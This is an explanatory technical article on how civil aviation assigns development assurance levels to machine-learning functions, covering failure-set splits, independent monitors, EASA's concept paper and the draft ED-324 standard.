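# Assurance levels, integral processes and explainability in safety-critical machine learning

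## What are assurance levels and integral processes?

An assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function or a piece of equipment, based on the harm that a failure could cause. Engineers must plan, review and test an airliner's flight-control software far more thoroughly than its seat-back entertainment software, and must keep far more evidence that they did. Civil aviation has five levels, from A, the most demanding, to E. Road vehicles, industrial plant, railways and medical devices have their own scales.

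Integral processes are activities that continue throughout a development. They include safety assessment and configuration management, which records the exact version of everything that went into each delivered product.

Engineers developed assurance levels and integral processes for designs that people write. In machine learning, an algorithm derives part of the design from examples, so some of the old methods of checking a design no longer work. Aviation regulators and manufacturers have been adapting their rules to this since about 2020, in more detail than any other industry.

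### Errors that have no failure rate

Hydraulic pumps wear out, and a manufacturer can estimate their failure rate by running many pumps for many hours and counting the failures. The rate might be one failure in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. A designer who needs a lower failure rate can fit two pumps. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

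This arithmetic does not work for development errors, which are mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy of the product contains the mistake from the first day, and the mistake takes effect whenever a certain combination of inputs occurs, so a second copy is no help. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two inertial reference units with identical software, one as a backup for the other. Both units tried to convert a value into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The backup unit shut down, the active unit shut down within a tenth of a second for the same reason, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence.

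Giving the error a probability would mean working out how likely the inputs that trigger it are to occur. An engineer can do that only after identifying the error, and will then remove it. The errors that matter are those nobody has found, and nobody can count them the way a manufacturer counts broken pumps.

Aviation regulators therefore set a numerical target for parts that break at random, but for development errors they demand written requirements, reviews, tests, records, and checks by people other than the designers. The worse the possible outcome, the more of this work the applicant has to do. Engineers call this approach development assurance. Its weakness is that the assurance level's letter describes how carefully people worked, and nobody can derive a failure rate from it.

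### Severity classes and level scales

The grading starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function can fail, called failure conditions, and sort them into five classes by how badly each would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The table gives the classes and targets in the regulators' guidance for large aeroplanes (AC 25.1309 in the United States, AMC 25.1309 in Europe), with the matching assurance level.

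| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
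| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | No numerical proof needed | D |
| No safety effect | None on safety | None | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ began as a rough apportionment of risk. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided 10⁻⁷ by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA, the United States regulator, has accepted a target of 10⁻⁶ for the lightest class of small aeroplane.

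The numerical target and the letter both apply. If a flight-control function could fail catastrophically, its designers must show by calculation that random hardware failures will cause this less than once in a billion hours, and they must also develop the function to level A. The letter applies first to the function, as its functional development assurance level (FDAL), and then to the items that carry it out (the separate pieces of software and hardware), as their item development assurance levels (IDALs). An item's level can differ from its function's because it also depends on the surrounding architecture.

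Air traffic control has two further scales. DO-278A, the guidance for software in ground systems, has assurance levels from AL 1, the highest, to AL 6. AL 1, 2 and 3 correspond to airborne levels A, B and C, AL 5 and 6 correspond to D and E, and AL 4 has no airborne counterpart. ED-153, a European guideline for air navigation service providers, has software assurance levels from SWAL 1, the highest, to SWAL 4.

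These scales do not correspond exactly, and the mismatch already affects machine learning. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, will at first accept no trained model whose items are at level A or B, AL 1 to 3, or SWAL 1 or 2. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting the industry's own standard, and its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give the highest permitted levels as C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. The draft standard would therefore cover a ground system at AL 3, which EASA is not yet ready to approve.

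### The integral processes

Two documents govern most of the work on an aircraft's systems and software. ARP4754, from SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers the software in those systems. Each has a list of integral processes, and the lists differ because the documents differ in scope.

ARP4754A, the 2010 revision, has eight:

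- safety assessment
- assignment of development assurance levels
- requirements capture
- requirements validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete
- implementation verification, which checks that the product meets them
- configuration management
- process assurance, which checks that people followed the plans they had agreed
- coordination with the certification authority

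Revision B followed in December 2023, together with a new edition of ARP4761, the companion volume on methods of safety assessment.

Level assignment is on the list because an item's level depends on the architecture, which changes during development. If the designers drop an independent monitor halfway through, an item that was safe at level C may need level B, so engineers have to recheck the levels when the architecture changes.

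DO-178C has only four integral processes: software verification, software configuration management, software quality assurance and certification liaison. Validation is not included because the system engineers validate the requirements before they hand them to the programmers. A programmer who works to DO-178C therefore has to show that the software does what the requirements state, but not that the requirements are right.

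Explainability is on neither list. In aviation guidance, it roughly means the ability to give people usable information on how a system produces its results. Software written by people needed no separate process for this because reviewers could read the source code to see how it worked. EASA now treats explainability as part of assurance for machine learning, alongside the controls on data and training. It also uses the phrase "integral processes" more loosely than the two standards do, applying it to the safety, security and ethics assessments of an AI application because these continue all the way to approval.

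### What training produces

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In supervised learning, the kind aviation has taken up first, engineers collect examples and label each with the correct answer. For a camera-based landing aid, the examples might be pictures of the ground ahead, each labelled with the position of the runway. The training program runs a picture through the function and measures how far the output is from the label. It then changes the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

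When the engineers are satisfied, they stop training and freeze the weights. The result is the trained model, and running it on new inputs is called inference. Engineers train the model on the ground, on large computers, often using programming languages unsuitable for aircraft. Only inference runs on board. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and its first approvals are for learned AI. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE also covers only models that do not adapt after training.

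A trained model is of little use by itself. The landing aid needs conventional software to crop and rescale the camera picture before the model receives it, and to turn the model's output into a position that the autopilot can use. A flaw in the cropping can ruin the result, just as a flaw in the model's weights can. The committee therefore groups one or more models with the data processing they need to run, and treats this group, called the machine-learning constituent, as a single entity for assurance.

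The constituent is a separate level between the system and the item. Existing standards still apply to the system above it and to ordinary hardware and software below it, and the new rules cover the constituent itself. SAE International and EUROCAE allow the constituent either to contain several items or to be part of one item. EASA's slightly older definition describes only the first arrangement, a bounded collection of items, at least one of which contains a model.

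### Two habits that fail

Programmers of certified software trace each line of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have executed. Much of their evidence depends on these two practices. A very small example shows why neither helps much with a neural network, the type of model behind most current proposals.

Take the requirement that the system shall warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. A programmer might write:

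`if height < 500 and gear_up: warn()`

A reviewer can compare the requirement with the line of code and find the 500 in both. A line with no requirement behind it is easy to spot. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as part of the foundation of software certification.

Structural coverage catches what the reviewer misses, and it is useful mainly for finding behaviour that nobody asked for. The engineers derive their tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests reached. Suppose somebody has left in a line that mutes the warning while the crew is using the emergency radio frequency. No requirement mentions the radio, so no test makes that line run, and the coverage report shows a gap that someone has to explain.

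Now suppose that a training program has produced a network for the same task. Let *h* be the height in hundreds of feet, and let *g* be 1 with the gear up and 0 with it down. The network has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and it issues a warning when *s* is above zero:

- *a* = max(0, 1.3 − 0.4*h* + 0.9*g*)
- *b* = max(0, 0.7 + 0.2*h* − 0.5*g*)
- *s* = 1.1*a* − 1.6*b*

None of the eight weights here stands for 500 feet. A reviewer can link all eight, as a group, to the one requirement, but that link doesn't show whether the weights are right, since it would look the same if they were wrong.

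They are wrong. In a test of the network at 200 feet with the gear up, *a* is 1.4, *b* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.58, so the crew gets a warning, as it should. That single test executes every line and activates both neurons. Two more tests, at 200 feet with the gear down and at 800 feet with the gear up, give *s* = −1.21 and *s* = −2.88, so the crew correctly gets no warning. The final comparison has now come out both true and false, so the testing is complete by the usual measures.

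At 400 feet with the gear up, however, *s* is −0.94 and the crew gets no warning. At 20 feet with the gear down, *s* is about 0.16, so the crew would get a false alarm on every normal landing. That alarm is not in the requirements, so it is unintended behaviour in the strict sense. Such an alarm would probably have needed its own code in the hand-written program, and the coverage report could have exposed it. The network uses the same eight numbers to produce both right and wrong answers, so it has no unexecuted part to find.

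The example is a little unfair to testers, because any competent tester would have tried 499 and 501 feet and caught the first fault. A hand-written program with the wrong threshold would also have passed the three tests, though a reviewer could have seen the wrong number in the code. But a network that takes in a camera picture has hundreds of thousands of inputs instead of two, and nobody can list all the boundaries that should be tested. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, note that every input to a real network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can bring coverage to 100%.

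The code that carries out the multiplications and additions is still ordinary software, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way. The difficulty lies in the weights, which come from the data. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, concludes that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it. An assessor who wants to know why the false alarm occurs at 20 feet will learn more from the training examples, which perhaps included very few landings, than from the eight numbers.

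### Who writes the rules, and where they stand

Regulators such as EASA and the FAA set the objectives that an applicant must achieve, and they recognise means of compliance, which are accepted ways to show that the applicant has achieved them. Industry committees write most of the detailed standards that serve as means of compliance. For example, an international committee wrote DO-178C, which became the common method for software in Europe and the US after both regulators recognised it, but machine learning has no such standard yet.

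SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed whether the existing standards suit machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its conclusion that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. The committee has been writing the missing standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, since then.

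ED-324's target publication date keeps moving back. An older version of EUROCAE's web page for the working group gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

EASA has meanwhile published its own guidance, mainly in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). The "Level 1 & 2" in the paper's title refers to EASA's scale of how much authority a system has relative to the human, which is unrelated to assurance levels. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system works in a team with one. Issue 02 is not binding. EASA offers it as an early view of what it is likely to expect, and can refer to it in individual certification projects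 until formal rules exist.

EASA is developing formal rules in two steps. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The notice contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second notice is to adapt this general framework to particular fields of aviation. In its terms of reference for the rulemaking task, EASA names Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis for the work, so the paper matters more than its informal status suggests. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on the first notice closed in March, and as of September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second notice.

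On 3 June 2026 the agency also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper under its current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic; and Level 3 applications, where the human may be remote or absent. Because Issue 03 is a proposal, Issue 02 remains the settled text.

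The FAA has written less and started from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy and contains no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its principles include using existing processes wherever they are adequate and beginning with functions of low criticality. The FAA settles new questions case by case, in documents called issue papers. One covers a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot.

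The two regulators also want different things from ED-324. EASA needs a standard to support its new rules and worries that ED-324 will arrive too late. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the model installed in the aircraft.

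## How is a machine-learning function assigned its level?

Engineers set a function's level before they decide how to build it. The level depends on how the function's failure would affect the aircraft, and a runway shown in the wrong place is equally dangerous whether a neural network or hand-written geometry computed its position. EASA has therefore kept the existing procedure for learned functions. In Issue 02, it lets applicants for airborne systems assign levels with ARP4754B and ARP4761, "with adaptation". Late in the procedure, engineers face the difficult decision of whether a second, independent part of the system can lower the network's level.

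The example is again a camera-based landing aid. In Issue 02, EASA works through one designed by Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. A network finds the runway in the camera picture, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the glide path. The pilot uses the system only in daylight and weather good enough to fly by eye.

EASA classifies the system's worst failure conditions as hazardous. The example treats an undetected wrong position as the hazardous condition. It uses the assurance levels for large aeroplanes, although the rules for some small aeroplanes allow lower levels.

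### Functions and failure conditions

The functional hazard assessment starts with a list of functions. The landing aid's four functions are to detect a runway, provide guidance for landing on it, monitor the system, and exchange data with the rest of the aircraft. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped or gave a wrong output, and whether the crew would know. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, they look for failure conditions in the functions of the whole aeroplane and of each system, and in individual pieces of equipment.

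Losing the guidance function with a warning might be a minor failure condition, because the pilot can look out of the window and land by eye. Wrong guidance would have the same effect if the system reports the fault. Wrong guidance without any warning would be hazardous, because the pilot may follow the display down to a point short of the runway.

The severity of a failure depends heavily on whether the system warns of it and on who is flying the aircraft. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) assessed a camera system that detects other aircraft. They classed a loss of the function as minor if the system warns the pilot. Without a warning, they classed it as major if the sky is empty and hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course. For a fully autonomous aircraft, they classed an unannounced loss with another aircraft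 on a collision course as catastrophic.

The same learned method can therefore have very different levels in two installations. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, studied a learned system that identifies which device is connected to a shared avionics computer by measuring how the voltage changes with the current. The system is level D when used for cabin lighting and level A when used for emergency lighting. If it detects nothing and the lamps stay dark, the failure has no safety effect for cabin lighting but is hazardous for emergency lighting.

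If the function mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, it could start a fire, which Luettig and colleagues class as catastrophic. They do not limit the fire hazard to the emergency lighting, so level D for the cabin version looks defensible only if some other protection prevents the fire.

The landing aid's level also depends on how it is used. EASA expects that connecting the system to an autopilot would make its failure conditions more severe, even though the network's weights would stay the same.

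### Failure sets and split levels

The next step is to work out which errors could cause the condition, and whether any of them could do so alone. Beland (2008), a Boeing engineer, explained the method to an FAA conference in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, while an SAE committee was drafting revision A of ARP4754. Beland described a functional failure set as a single function or item, or a specific group of them, whose failure or error leads to the failure condition. Each function or item in the set is called a member.

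If one function can cause the condition alone, the set has one member and that function gets the full level. If two functions must both go wrong, the set has two members. As long as the two are independent, the applicant may assign the full level to one and a lower level to the other, or assign both the level one below the full level.

| Failure condition | Single member, or members that are not independent | One independent member carries the level | Two independent members share it |
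|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others no lower than C | Two at B, others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, others no lower than D | Two at C, others no lower than D |
| Major | C | One at C, others by their own effects | Two at D, others by their own effects |

The limits for the other members are minimums, so the shorthand "one at A, the rest at C" is incomplete. Each of these members takes the level required for its own worst effect across all the failure conditions it contributes to, or the minimum if that is higher. For example, a third member of a catastrophic set needs level B if it could also cause a hazardous condition by itself, although the table seems to permit C.

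All this wording comes from the 2008 draft, which used earlier names for FDAL and IDAL. Revision B has since changed parts of the assignment process, so an applicant has to take the exact text from the current edition.

A split lowers the level of the members but not the level of the whole. The engineers who combine the members into a working system must still work to level A for a catastrophic condition and level B for a hazardous one. The regulators' software specialists who commented on the draft objected to this. Beland answered that two level B items don't easily make a level A function, and that the committee did not mean to endorse n-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of the same program.

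Another worry was that applicants would apply the table to its own results, which Beland mockingly called "DALgebra". By that reasoning, if A = B × B and B = C × C, then A = C × C × C × C, and four level C items would support a catastrophic function. The committee blocked this by requiring engineers to stay in the row of the original failure condition, however many times they divide the function. In the catastrophic row, every division must leave at least one member at A or two at B.

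The multiplication signs are a joke, because nobody derived the table from error rates. Beland listed the habit of linking probabilities to development assurance levels among the problems the committee wanted to correct. The table seems to reflect a judgement that two independent developments will seldom contain mistakes that take effect together. That is plausible for careful teams with different designs, but it depends entirely on the developments being independent.

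Engineers use the table first to set the FDALs of functions, then to set the IDALs of items. A function or item that contributes to several failure conditions takes the highest level that any of them requires. These assignments become difficult to track when there are many conditions and items. *DALculus*, by Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, formalises the rules of revision A and provides a tool that checks or optimises an assignment.

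The draft also allowed a lower level for systems that protect against an outside threat, such as windshear or fire, depending partly on how rare the threat is. Beland excluded operations that a crew plans in advance, such as automatic landings. Every flight ends with an approach, so the landing aid can't be given a lower level as a defence against a rare threat.

### The runway system with and without a monitor

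When the network is used alone, a wrong position from the guidance function is enough to cause the hazardous condition, so the failure set has one member and the guidance function gets FDAL B. The network, the software that crops the picture, and the software that filters the result are the items that carry out this function. An uncaught error in any of them produces a wrong runway position, so all three get IDAL B.

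The applicant can't count the pilot's eyesight as a second member, because the hazard assessment already accounts for the pilot's likely reaction. EASA will not at first accept a constituent with level B items, and the draft of ED-324 goes no higher than level C, so the design can't be approved under either document.

The system could also include a monitor with no learned parts, which calculates where the runway should be from the aircraft's satellite navigation position and the runway's coordinates. If the camera system's answer differs by more than a set limit, the monitor removes the guidance and warns the pilot. EASA mentions comparisons with satellite navigation and radio landing systems in its runway example, but as a way of choosing which data to record in service.

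A wrong position now goes undetected only if the network misplaces the runway and the monitor fails to catch it. If these two failures are independent, the applicant has these choices under the hazardous row of the table.

| Design | Guidance, including the network | Monitor | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | B | None | B |
| Monitor carries the level | D | B | B |
| Network carries the level | B | D | B |
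| Both share the level | C | C | B |

In the second row, the network has level D because the assessment classed the effect of a network error that the monitor catches as minor. The pilot loses the guidance but receives a warning. If losing the guidance at 100 feet were a major failure condition, the network would need level C.

The display is outside this arrangement. It could cause the hazardous condition on its own by showing a correct position wrongly after the monitor had approved it. It therefore stays at level B, which display manufacturers routinely work to.

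Availability also limits the choice. Beland noted that if one member is available much more often than the other, it should generally have the higher level. If poor satellite reception in mountain valleys made the monitor unavailable, the camera system's network could give guidance on those approaches without being checked. The designers would have to withhold the guidance whenever the monitor is unavailable.

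The split works because the monitor turns an undetected error into an announced loss of the function, which does little harm. The same monitor would be much less useful on a system that has to keep working. If an autopilot were following the camera close to the ground, losing the guidance could itself be dangerous. In the emergency lighting system of Luettig and colleagues, a monitor that shut the system down after a doubtful identification would directly cause the hazardous condition, because the lamps would stay dark. Luettig and colleagues call for dissimilar, redundant parts instead.

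The assigned level also depends on the monitor's comparison limit. Suppose the monitor allows a difference of 50 metres because satellite positions and stored coordinates have their own errors. A network error of 40 metres then triggers no warning. If that error is enough to bring the aircraft down short of the runway, the network can still cause the hazardous condition alone, and the failure set again has only one member. To use the lower levels, the applicant has to show that every network error below the limit is harmless.

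### What independence requires

Beland distinguished functional independence from design independence. Functionally independent members have different functions and requirements, which protects against a mistake in a shared requirement or a shared misreading of it. Members with design independence have different designs, which protects against common errors in hardware, software, programming languages and design tools. FDALs depend on functional independence and IDALs on design independence, and one does not guarantee the other.

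If two independent functions run on the same processor, the processor needs the level of the whole failure condition. This would apply to EASA's runway example, where all the monitoring functions except a check on the camera run on the same main processing unit as the cropping and filtering software. EASA does not claim that the monitoring is independent of that software, but an applicant who wanted the lower levels would have to move the monitoring to other hardware or develop the shared unit to level B.

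Physically separating two units, and separating the people who design from those who verify, are good practice, but Beland gave them no influence on the level. Much of the separation in machine-learning projects is of this kind. In the runway example, one group prepares the training data and another prepares the test data, which the developers cannot see. This makes the test of the network fairer but doesn't give the network an independent partner.

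Beland's list of shared errors omits training data because it was meant for designs that people write, but the reasoning extends to training data fairly easily. Labelled examples specify much of what detailed requirements specify in a hand-written program, so two networks trained on the same labelled pictures share requirements, even if their architectures are completely different.

In EASA's runway example, people mark the four corners of the runway in every picture. Some runways have a stretch of pavement before the point where aircraft may touch down. If labellers are instructed to mark the start of that pavement, both networks will learn to place the runway too close, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

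Gaps in the data have a similar effect. If the collection contains no wet runways with the sun low ahead, neither network can learn what they look like, and both should be expected to fail on them together. Cima and colleagues similarly argue that where training data are thin, a large error on one picture from a camera makes a large error on the next more likely, and filters that assume unrelated errors then fail.

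A monitor with no learned parts avoids some of these problems but can introduce others. Suppose it finds the runway edges by applying classical image processing to images from the same camera. If the camera's mounting has shifted by one degree, the line of sight is off by about 50 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres, and both methods give the same wrong position.

The satellite-based monitor has a different sensor and contains nothing learned, but it is not independent of the network if it uses the same program that generated the network's training labels. A developer might generate those labels automatically from satellite positions and a runway database, because marking corners by hand is slow. If the program puts every height 30 metres too high, the network learns the error and the monitor repeats it.

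For this reason, a list of differences between two designs is not enough. In Issue 02, EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to take particular care that they get the improvement they expect, for example by checking that independent items have uncorrelated errors. In an invented example, the network is badly wrong on 1% of approaches and the monitor is unable to catch an error on 1%. If these events are unrelated, both happen on one approach in 10,000.

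Now suppose that all failures occur in low sun, which affects 2% of approaches, and that each member fails on half of those. Each still fails on 1% of all approaches, but they now fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of them, or one in 200. That is fifty times as often, and it can happen even if the two share no code, data or labels, as long as both are more likely to fail in the same conditions.

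An applicant can measure this correlation only if the test data include low-sun conditions. If those conditions were missing from both the training and test data, the two members would appear reliable and their errors uncorrelated.

### Where the constituent sits

SAE International and EUROCAE describe the machine-learning constituent as the point where work passes from the conventional system and safety processes to the new development process. The system's hazard assessment and architecture therefore determine the constituent's level, and the rules for the constituent then set how much evidence that level requires.

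In category 1, the constituent contains several items. The landing aid would fit this category if the network ran on its own processor, with the cropping and filtering software as separate items. Each item has its own IDAL, and engineers could look for independence among the items under the ordinary ARP4754 rules. They might argue that the filter rejects implausible outputs from the network, so the function fails only if both go wrong at once, and each therefore needs only level C.

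In category 2, the constituent is part of a single item, such as one program that contains the network, the cropping code and the display code. An item has only one IDAL, so everything in it takes the level of its most critical part. If a network that only suggests radio frequencies were in the same item as a level B display function, it would have to meet level B and would then be outside the scope of the draft standard.

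The categories do not raise or lower a level by themselves, but they affect where an applicant can claim independence. A category 2 item has no separate parts between which to claim it. An applicant who wants a low level for a network has a reason to keep critical functions out of the network's item and to make sure that faults cannot pass between that item and those functions.

The boundary of a category 1 constituent can also affect whether EASA accepts it. In the runway example, the main processing unit may have to be at level B because it also runs the monitor. If the constituent includes the cropping software on that unit, it includes a level B item, and EASA would not initially accept it, even with the network itself at level C.

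### What the rule against reduction forbids

Besides setting a ceiling on assurance levels, EASA states in Issue 02, in both the safety assessment and the chapter on proportionality, that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". It attributes this to limited experience and intends to revisit the limitation when it has more. The sentence doesn't specify what counts as a reduction, and whether the landing aid's design is acceptable depends on that definition.

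On a narrow reading, the rule applies only inside the constituent. Engineers assign a level to the constituent as a whole, and every item in it gets that level. The argument that the filter catches the network's mistakes would then fail, because both are in the same constituent. The separate satellite-based monitor would still count, so the constituent could be at level C in a function whose failure is hazardous.

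On a broad reading, the network must have the full level of the function it serves, regardless of what surrounds it. The landing aid would stay at level B with or without a monitor. The way engineers use the word "reduction" gives this reading some support. Beland, who thought the word a misnomer, said that a reduction arises when a function has a lower level than its parent function. A level C guidance function within a level B system would therefore be a reduction.

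The text of Issue 02 fits the narrow reading better. EASA limits the ban to items within constituents and tells applicants to assign levels "down to the AI/ML constituent level" using ARP4754B, whose method considers architecture. It also tells them to derive independence requirements to support the architecture. If the network had to keep the full level in every design, those requirements could still improve reliability but would not affect the level.

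EASA allows different constituents in one system to have different levels. This does not confirm that architecture counts, since two constituents can have different levels simply because they contribute to different failure conditions, with no split between them.

As written, the rule forbids dividing a level among the parts of a constituent, but it does not clearly forbid assigning a lower level to a whole constituent that has an independent partner outside it. An applicant with a design like the landing aid would be wise to get EASA's agreement to the lower level before building anything, because Issue 02 is not binding and the rule could arguably be read to forbid this too.

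### The CoDANN II argument for a high level

CoDANN II, a study that EASA carried out with Daedalean in 2020 and 2021, points towards the stricter view. In it, Cima and colleagues examined a popular proposal for getting complex software approved without assuring it in full. The proposal comes from ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that EASA has not recognised as a means of compliance. Under this proposal, engineers surround the complex function with a rigorously developed monitor, switch and simple backup. When the monitor detects danger, the switch transfers control to the backup, so the complex function can have a low assurance level or even remain a black box.

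In one of their examples, an automated taxiing system follows a runway centreline identified by a neural network. The monitor stops the aircraft if navigation sensors show it drifting too far, if a classical vision program disagrees with the network, or if the images look unlike the training data. Cima and colleagues accept that such a design can be valid where it is possible, but they object to treating it as a general substitute for assuring the network.

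First, they doubt that a safe backup is always available. Braking to a standstill is simple, but an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in more danger than a moving one. The monitor may also be as hard to build as the network it monitors, because recognising that another vehicle has strayed onto the runway requires much the same ability to interpret images. They argue that if the monitor becomes that complex, engineers would get a more reliable system by putting the effort into the main function.

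A combination of safe parts may still be unsafe, since switching between controllers can produce behaviour that is hard to analyse. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, however frequent they were, and would give no assurance that the network performs its intended function.

Cima and colleagues conclude from this that the network, the tracking software and the detector for unfamiliar inputs should together have a high assurance level, and that an ASTM-style monitor around them cannot reduce it. They would make this level manageable to meet by keeping the network's task small. The network examines one image at a time, and conventional software handles everything that depends on movement between images.

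The objections are weaker for the landing aid than for the systems they were first raised against, because the aid's backup is a pilot who can see the runway and its monitor just subtracts one position from another. A sceptic could reply that a monitor accurate enough to catch every hazardous error is accurate enough to guide the landing, which would make the camera unnecessary. Whether that is right depends on the comparison limit, which in turn depends on how large an error the pilot can safely correct by eye.

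The ASTM arrangement is also more permissive than ARP4754, whose table requires at least level D for every member of a hazardous failure set and so excludes a black box with no assurance. An argument against leaving a network unassured therefore does not by itself count against a level C network with a level C monitor, although CoDANN II's conclusion seems broad enough to cover both. Cima and colleagues suggest that future work may find ways to give credit for such monitors.

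The study relies on reasoning, includes no experiment comparing the two approaches, and carries a disclaimer that it is not binding advice. Its "high" level is relative and has no assigned letter. EASA and Daedalean left the section assigning levels to the traffic detector out of the public version for confidentiality. The hazard table remains, and its worst conditions are classified as hazardous when the system advises a pilot and catastrophic when the aircraft flies itself. Without a split, these correspond to levels B and A, respectively.

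## What does the level change, and why do the first aviation rules exclude the highest levels?

The assurance level determines how much work an applicant must do and who must check it. For conventional software, DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. EASA lists about 130 objectives for learned systems in Issue 02 and adjusts them in a similar way, which it calls modulation. The adjustment depends on the assurance level of the item that contains the model and on the system's AI level, which reflects the system's authority relative to the human.

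### Objectives at levels C and D

For each objective, EASA's table shows whether an applicant at a given assurance level should satisfy it, should satisfy it "with independence", or may decide whether to satisfy it. "With independence" means that someone other than the person who did the work checks the result. This is different from the independence between functions that lets an applicant split a level.

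The comparison below follows the most likely reading of EASA's symbols, and an applicant would have to confirm the level D entries with the agency.

| Objective | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the trained model's performance on the test data (LM-09) | Applies | Applies |
| Give numerical bounds on how well the model will generalise to new data (LM-04) | Applies | Applicant's choice |
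| Identify who, apart from end users, needs explanations of the system (EXP-01) | Applies | Applicant's choice |
| Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight (EXP-09) | Applies | Applies |

Suppose a network gives the right answer in 99% of 10,000 test cases. At level D, the applicant has to report that figure and check the network against its requirements. At level C, the applicant must also state how far its accuracy could fall below 99% on flights that are not in the test set, and justify the number. This extra task is much harder because it concerns data nobody has collected.

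The two explainability objectives have a similar effect. After an incident with a level D system, an investigator would still have the recorded data, but the applicant might not have prepared a method for explaining what the network did with that data.

Several other objectives seem to become optional at level D, including showing that the training process is reproducible, building in a check that inputs are within the specified range, and deciding whether the system needs an extra layer of protection. Most objectives on requirements and data remain, as do the tests of the model's robustness. A level D applicant therefore still has to show that the finished model works, but can provide much less evidence about how training produced it.

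### How much authority the system has

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the six AI levels in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on Proposed Issue 03, describes each more fully. The table combines the two accounts.

| AI level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person perceive or understand the situation | Makes every decision |
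| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Carries out actions that help a person reach a goal | Can override it at any time |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can step in, for example after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override it |

In its 2026 conference paper, EASA also lists a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without interacting with an end user or contributing to a decision.

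The landing aid has a low AI level and a high assurance level. It is Level 1 because it only shows the pilot a position, but its network needs IDAL B when used alone. A system that set the cabin temperature by itself, with no controls for the crew or passengers, could be the opposite case. It would be Level 3B, but if separate hardware kept the temperature within safe limits, the worst it could do would be to make people uncomfortable, so its assurance level would be D or E.

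EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality. The word "rather" is needed because the two tend to rise together when a function can do serious harm. For example, if the landing aid steered the aircraft through the autopilot, its AI level and the severity of its failure conditions would both rise.

A higher AI level mainly adds objectives on human factors. One requires that the system can change how it and the pilot divide tasks, which would make no sense for a display that only shows a position. EASA's proposed rules concentrate on the lower levels. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the first notice prepares for AI-based assistance and teaming between humans and AI. Mitchell says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

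### Where the first rules stop

Draft 7 of ED-324 covers only fixed models trained offline by supervised learning, up to level C, AL 3 or SWAL 2. SAE International and EUROCAE still require the ordinary hazard assessment, and if it gives a level above these limits, the applicant cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

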